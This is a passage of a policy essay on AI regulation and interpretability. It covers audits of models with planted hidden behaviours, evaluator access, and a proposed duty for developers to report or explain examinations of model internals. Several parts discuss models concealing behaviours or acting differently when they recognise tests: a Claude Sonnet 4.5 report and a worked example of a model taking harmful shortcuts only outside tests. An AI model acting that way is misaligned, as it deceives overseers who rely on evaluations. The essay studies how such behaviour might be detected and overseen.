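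The experts might not recognise a dangerous neuron anyway, because the danger may lie in a combination of parts that are harmless separately. Objecting to Cammarata's essay, Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. Five million neurons can form about 12.5 trillion pairs, and a mechanism could involve dozens of neurons.

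Even 2% of neuron poles, Cammarata's lowest estimate of the share he doesn't understand, would be 200,000 poles in a model with five million neurons. Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of the founders of the field, has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Cammarata's results are a reason to be more optimistic, but if a developer wanted to hide something, or training rewarded concealment, the hidden material would not be in the parts that are easiest to read.

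Contests with planted behaviours show how often an audit finds something that is there. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit detects a fraction *d* of hidden behaviours and never raises a false alarm, the remaining probability is 0.1(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.1*d*). The official's estimate would fall to about 4.5% with the 58% success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, but only to about 8% with the 22.2% average for the hardest models.

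Even these figures overstate what an official could learn from an audit. AuditBench counted an audit as a success if one of ten guesses was right, but an official would not know which guess to believe. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without it. The official also could not be confident which of the two detection rates would apply to a future frontier model, because Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their models it would most resemble.

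## Whether the law should require insight into model internals

Neither EU nor California law clearly requires developers to find out how their models produce answers. The Commission can investigate this under Article 92, but doesn't have to. People who agree that nobody fully understands these models still disagree about how the law should respond.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues against insisting that AI in medicine be explainable. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, London thinks explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. He points to drugs such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, which steadies people's moods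 for reasons that are still uncertain.

If the same is true of chatbots, a regulator needs to know how often a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, what the filter catches and whether the company kept its promises, but not why the model refuses. Process disclosure combined with testing can provide this information. An auditor can count how many weapons questions a model answers, and a court can compare the total with the limit the company promised, but a court couldn't check a promise to "understand" the model this way.

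*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports its "trust but verify" principle with case studies from consumer products and energy. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wants outside experts to test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails.

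Anthropic (2026) published a detailed version of this proposal, its Advanced AI Framework. Evaluators would get a developer's most capable models, its unredacted risk reports and reasonable answers to their questions. The framework doesn't specifically give them activations or ask developers to report interpretability work, although interpretability has been central to Anthropic's research since its founding. Evaluators might still get activations, because one of the framework's options would let a government agency act if an evaluator lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

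London's comparison with medicine is a good argument for compulsory testing but a weak one for disclosure alone. Before a drug company can sell a new medicine, it has to run trials and persuade a regulator that the results are good enough. Publishing a testing plan does not meet that requirement. SB 53 demands less, since a developer in California chooses its own tests and needs nobody's approval.

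It also assumes that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use. A pill cannot detect that it is in a clinical trial, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, which would be a fairly innocent explanation. But it could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

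Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, and running 100 times as many tests will make that figure more precise but no closer to 1%. They could make the tests more realistic, for instance with tasks from real customers, but they would still need a way to find out whether the model had recognised them as tests.

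Drug regulators also watch for harm after a medicine goes on sale, and AI regulators can do the same through incident reports. This works well for common, moderate harms but is a poor safeguard against the catastrophes SB 53 covers, because the first report might come only after many people had died.

These weaknesses give a regulator reason to want some evidence from a model's internals, particularly about whether the model recognises when it is being tested. They do not show that the regulator needs a complete explanation of how the model works; doctors prescribe lithium without a complete explanation of how it works.

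### Disclosure that misleads

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limitations of transparency, several of which apply to AI law. A regulator can see a system without understanding it, so one with a 200-page report may feel better informed than it is. A company can release so much material that readers miss what matters. A document also describes a system at one moment, and becomes outdated as the company changes the system.

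Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei conceding that, although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic's framework proposes that such reports should let the public reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has all the company's information. METR's reaction to the examples that Anthropic withheld from its August report suggests that this standard is hard to meet.

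*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access to models. An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which questions might defeat its safeguards. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which changes to a question would make a harmful answer more likely, and so find weaknesses that guessing would miss. An auditor who can train the model further can check whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share, and one who can see activations can investigate what causes a failure. Orgad and colleagues go further, arguing that without interpretability nobody can fully establish that a model's goals match human goals, because that depends on what the model is optimising for.

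But Ananny and Crawford's criticisms apply just as well to disclosures about a model's internals. A company could overwhelm an official with diagrams of a model's circuits more easily than with policy documents, since fewer people could tell which diagrams mattered. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system of people, institutions and technology instead of only the inside of the algorithm. Only process disclosure could reveal some of the worst facts in Anthropic's August report, such as that agents ran without monitoring.

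Casper and colleagues' argument is also more about access than understanding. An auditor can use gradients to find a question that defeats a safeguard, and report it, without learning how the model works. The AuditBench results don't refute the case for access, but they give lawmakers reason to expect that white-box auditors will not always find more.

The risk of misleading disclosure is therefore a strong reason to let someone independent check what a company publishes. It is a weaker reason to make the company explain how its model works, because an official might not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

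### The case for waiting

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei made the best-known case for understanding AI models quickly, but opposed requiring companies to do so by law. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how extremely powerful systems work. He hoped for a check-up, like an MRI scan for AI, that would detect a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive and weaknesses in safeguards. He expected the field to develop one within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI might arrive first.

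He still thought the scan was too undeveloped to require, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred a light rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which ones were behaving more responsibly.

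A premature standard could do harm. Suppose a law required developers to explain 80% of their models' neurons. Companies would have a strong incentive to adopt the loosest definition of "explain", and researchers who could have been improving the methods would spend their time labelling neurons. Amodei reports a similar problem with Anthropic's voluntary rules. He warns that a rigid list of requirements could omit some of the largest risks, while requirements that turn out to matter very little take up 95% of a company's compliance effort. A company can revise its policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* likewise recommends starting with flexible, lightweight standards.

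Amodei has commercial interests on both sides of this question. A rule about disclosing interpretability work would favour a company that does a lot of it, and he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn its research into a "unique advantage". But any developer also benefits from avoiding a duty it might fail to meet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his later proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. His interests are a reason to check his argument, but other researchers support its main premise. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability to have more practical influence, also say that the field lacks agreed standards for success.

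Security is another reason to wait. Wider access to a model's parameters makes them easier to steal, and even an honest evaluator might carry a trade secret to a rival. Disputes over this have already held up voluntary reviews. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because information relevant to a model's risks can also be information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

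The security objection has good partial answers. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through restricted remote connections or in secure rooms at the company, under legal duties of confidentiality. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) cites the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research system that hosts large models and lets researchers run experiments on their activations remotely. The researcher sends in an experiment and gets back the results, so the parameters never leave the host's computers. A company could also report its findings to the regulator confidentially, as it already does with a Model Report.

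These arrangements would reduce the risk of leaks but not eliminate it, since the results of enough experiments could help a competitor. They also would not address the objection that the methods are immature. That objection seems decisive against a law requiring companies to explain how their models work, because no company could comply, but it is much weaker against a law requiring them to look for particular things and report what they find.

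By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough, though he asked for compulsory testing rather than compulsory interpretability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals to embed evaluators in companies and limit the speed of AI development. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that the government could stop a company from training or using a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Such a rule might encourage interpretability research without mentioning it, because a company that could show why its safeguards worked would have a better case for continuing, if the regulator accepted that kind of evidence.

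### Between paperwork and a full explanation

Lawmakers could do several things short of requiring a full explanation, and they could combine them.

| Design | What it would reveal | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report whether they examined internals and what they found | Which companies looked, and their results | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Companies give empty answers or stop looking |
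| Independent evaluators get guaranteed white-box access | Weaknesses and causes that the company missed or left out | Secure facilities and scarce experts | Evaluators have too little time, or secrets leak |
| Public bodies test models | Behaviour in tests the company did not choose, and perhaps internals | Specialist staff and computing power | The agency falls behind, or models recognise its tests |
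| Governments fund interpretability research | Better methods, but nothing immediate about a particular model | Public money | Methods work only on small, open models |

A reporting duty is the cheapest option because it requires no new institution. Its weakness is that the company still examines everything itself and makes most of the choices.

Guaranteed access deals with that weakness, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows what it might involve. CNA reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, which is reviewing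 one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

Even METR does not routinely see the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This restriction could greatly limit work on internals, because someone who doesn't know how the layers fit together can run a ready-made probe but would struggle to design a new experiment. A legal right to white-box access would need to include enough information about the architecture for evaluators to interpret the activations.

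The arrangement mainly targets process. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims, as well as to help assess its models. That is a large job for six people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks they will use most of their capacity just keeping up with the company's documents. Krell argues that two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and that nobody should assume the other areas are safe.

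An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation also has a reason not to upset the company. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies, and that evaluators could draw on pooled funding. A law could require both this assignment system and the pooled funding.

Public bodies depend less on developers' goodwill if they have legal powers, as the Commission does in the EU. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to CSIS, but an executive order in June kept federal testing voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement in September. Under it, companies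 will have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their controls, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets no common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor might analyse activations while another's reads company policies, and both companies could claim to have been independently evaluated.

An agency that tests models needs to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they examine. If it can't, it may end up repeating the developer's own tests, which would catch dishonesty but few hidden faults.

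Public funding would make the other designs more useful over time. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. CSIS found few concrete details about how the administration would carry out these parts of the plan.

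FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* presents such research as a matter of national security, since interpretability could help people deploy advanced AI safely in high-stakes settings and find vulnerabilities in it. Economic reasons also support public funding. A company that publishes a better method pays for the research, while its competitors get the method free, so companies will probably do less of this research than the public would want. But a grant programme could easily produce papers that no regulator can use. Orgad and colleagues observe that researchers can publish a new method without showing that it has any practical application. Funders could require some grant recipients to compare their methods with simpler alternatives, using large models and realistic tasks.

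### A "report or explain" duty

Listed companies in the UK have long had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they haven't. A similar duty for model internals might read:

> Before releasing a model, the developer must tell the regulator whether anyone has examined the model's parameters or activations to check the developer's claims about its safety. If someone has, the developer must describe each examination, including any that found nothing, and state which claims the results support or weaken. If nobody has, the developer must explain why, state what other evidence supports each claim, and describe how that evidence could be wrong. The regulator may ask an independent evaluator to repeat an examination, and may not penalise a developer merely for reporting an unfavourable result. The developer must publish a summary, which may leave out trade secrets and anything that would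 weaken the model's safeguards.

Birch, the imaginary company whose researchers studied its chatbot's refusals, would have to report that the refusals depend more on certain phrases than on how dangerous the substance is. It would also have to state that this weakens its claim that the model reliably refuses dangerous questions. The regulator would then know to focus on the filter and test it with questions that avoid those phrases.

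Birch would have to describe its other analyses too. Suppose it looked for 20 different faults, using a method that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Even if the model had none of them, there would be about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one alarm. A regulator that saw only one result might overreact to an alarm or relax too soon after a reassuring result, and the full list would help it avoid both mistakes. But researchers at a large company might run hundreds of small experiments a week, and Birch's lawyers would argue that most were exploratory and did not check any safety claim. To verify this, the regulator would need to be able to inspect the research records occasionally.

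The EU code already requires Birch to report the weakness it found, so the duty would change more for Alder, which relied on behavioural tests and a filter. At present, Alder can leave an official to notice that nobody examined its model's internals. Under the duty, it would have to state this, and also admit that its test scores could be misleading if the model recognised the tests or if users found wordings that the testers had not tried. The official could use this admission to insist on a wider safety margin.

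After a year or two, however, Alder's explanation might become a standard paragraph, copied by every company, saying that current methods were too immature to be useful. Companies have already answered specific questions in the EU's training-data template with generalities. The regulator could make stock answers harder to give by publishing a short list of narrow questions that someone has already investigated in a large model, such as whether the model recognises safety tests without mentioning it. Alder would then have to explain why it had not attempted a check that Anthropic had carried out on several models.

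A less scrupulous company might train one crude probe on a few hundred questions and report that it had examined its model. Requiring companies to link each result to a safety claim would expose some of these inadequate examinations, since a probe that detects the names of chemicals supports almost no claim about refusals. An independent evaluator could expose others by repeating the work. Neither safeguard would help much unless the regulator had staff who could recognise a bad probe.

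The ban on penalties for unfavourable results is meant to stop Birch from deciding that it is safer not to look, but it cannot entirely remove the incentive to avoid looking. Customers and journalists would read the published summary, and "refusals depend on certain phrases" sounds worse than "we did not examine this". Birch might also face a demand for a better filter, which would be a burden even if it is not a penalty.

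The duty would still be process disclosure, because Alder could comply in full without examining its model's internals. To require mechanistic evidence, lawmakers would have to remove the option to explain, which they could do one question at a time. They could sensibly remove it for a question once auditors using internals had repeatedly outperformed auditors without them in contests where the organisers knew the right answer. Few questions would meet that condition today. Whether a model recognises that it is being tested is a promising candidate, because Anthropic found signs of such recognition in Mythos Preview's activations far more often than in its text. To run the contest, though, researchers would first need models whose true rate of recognition they knew.
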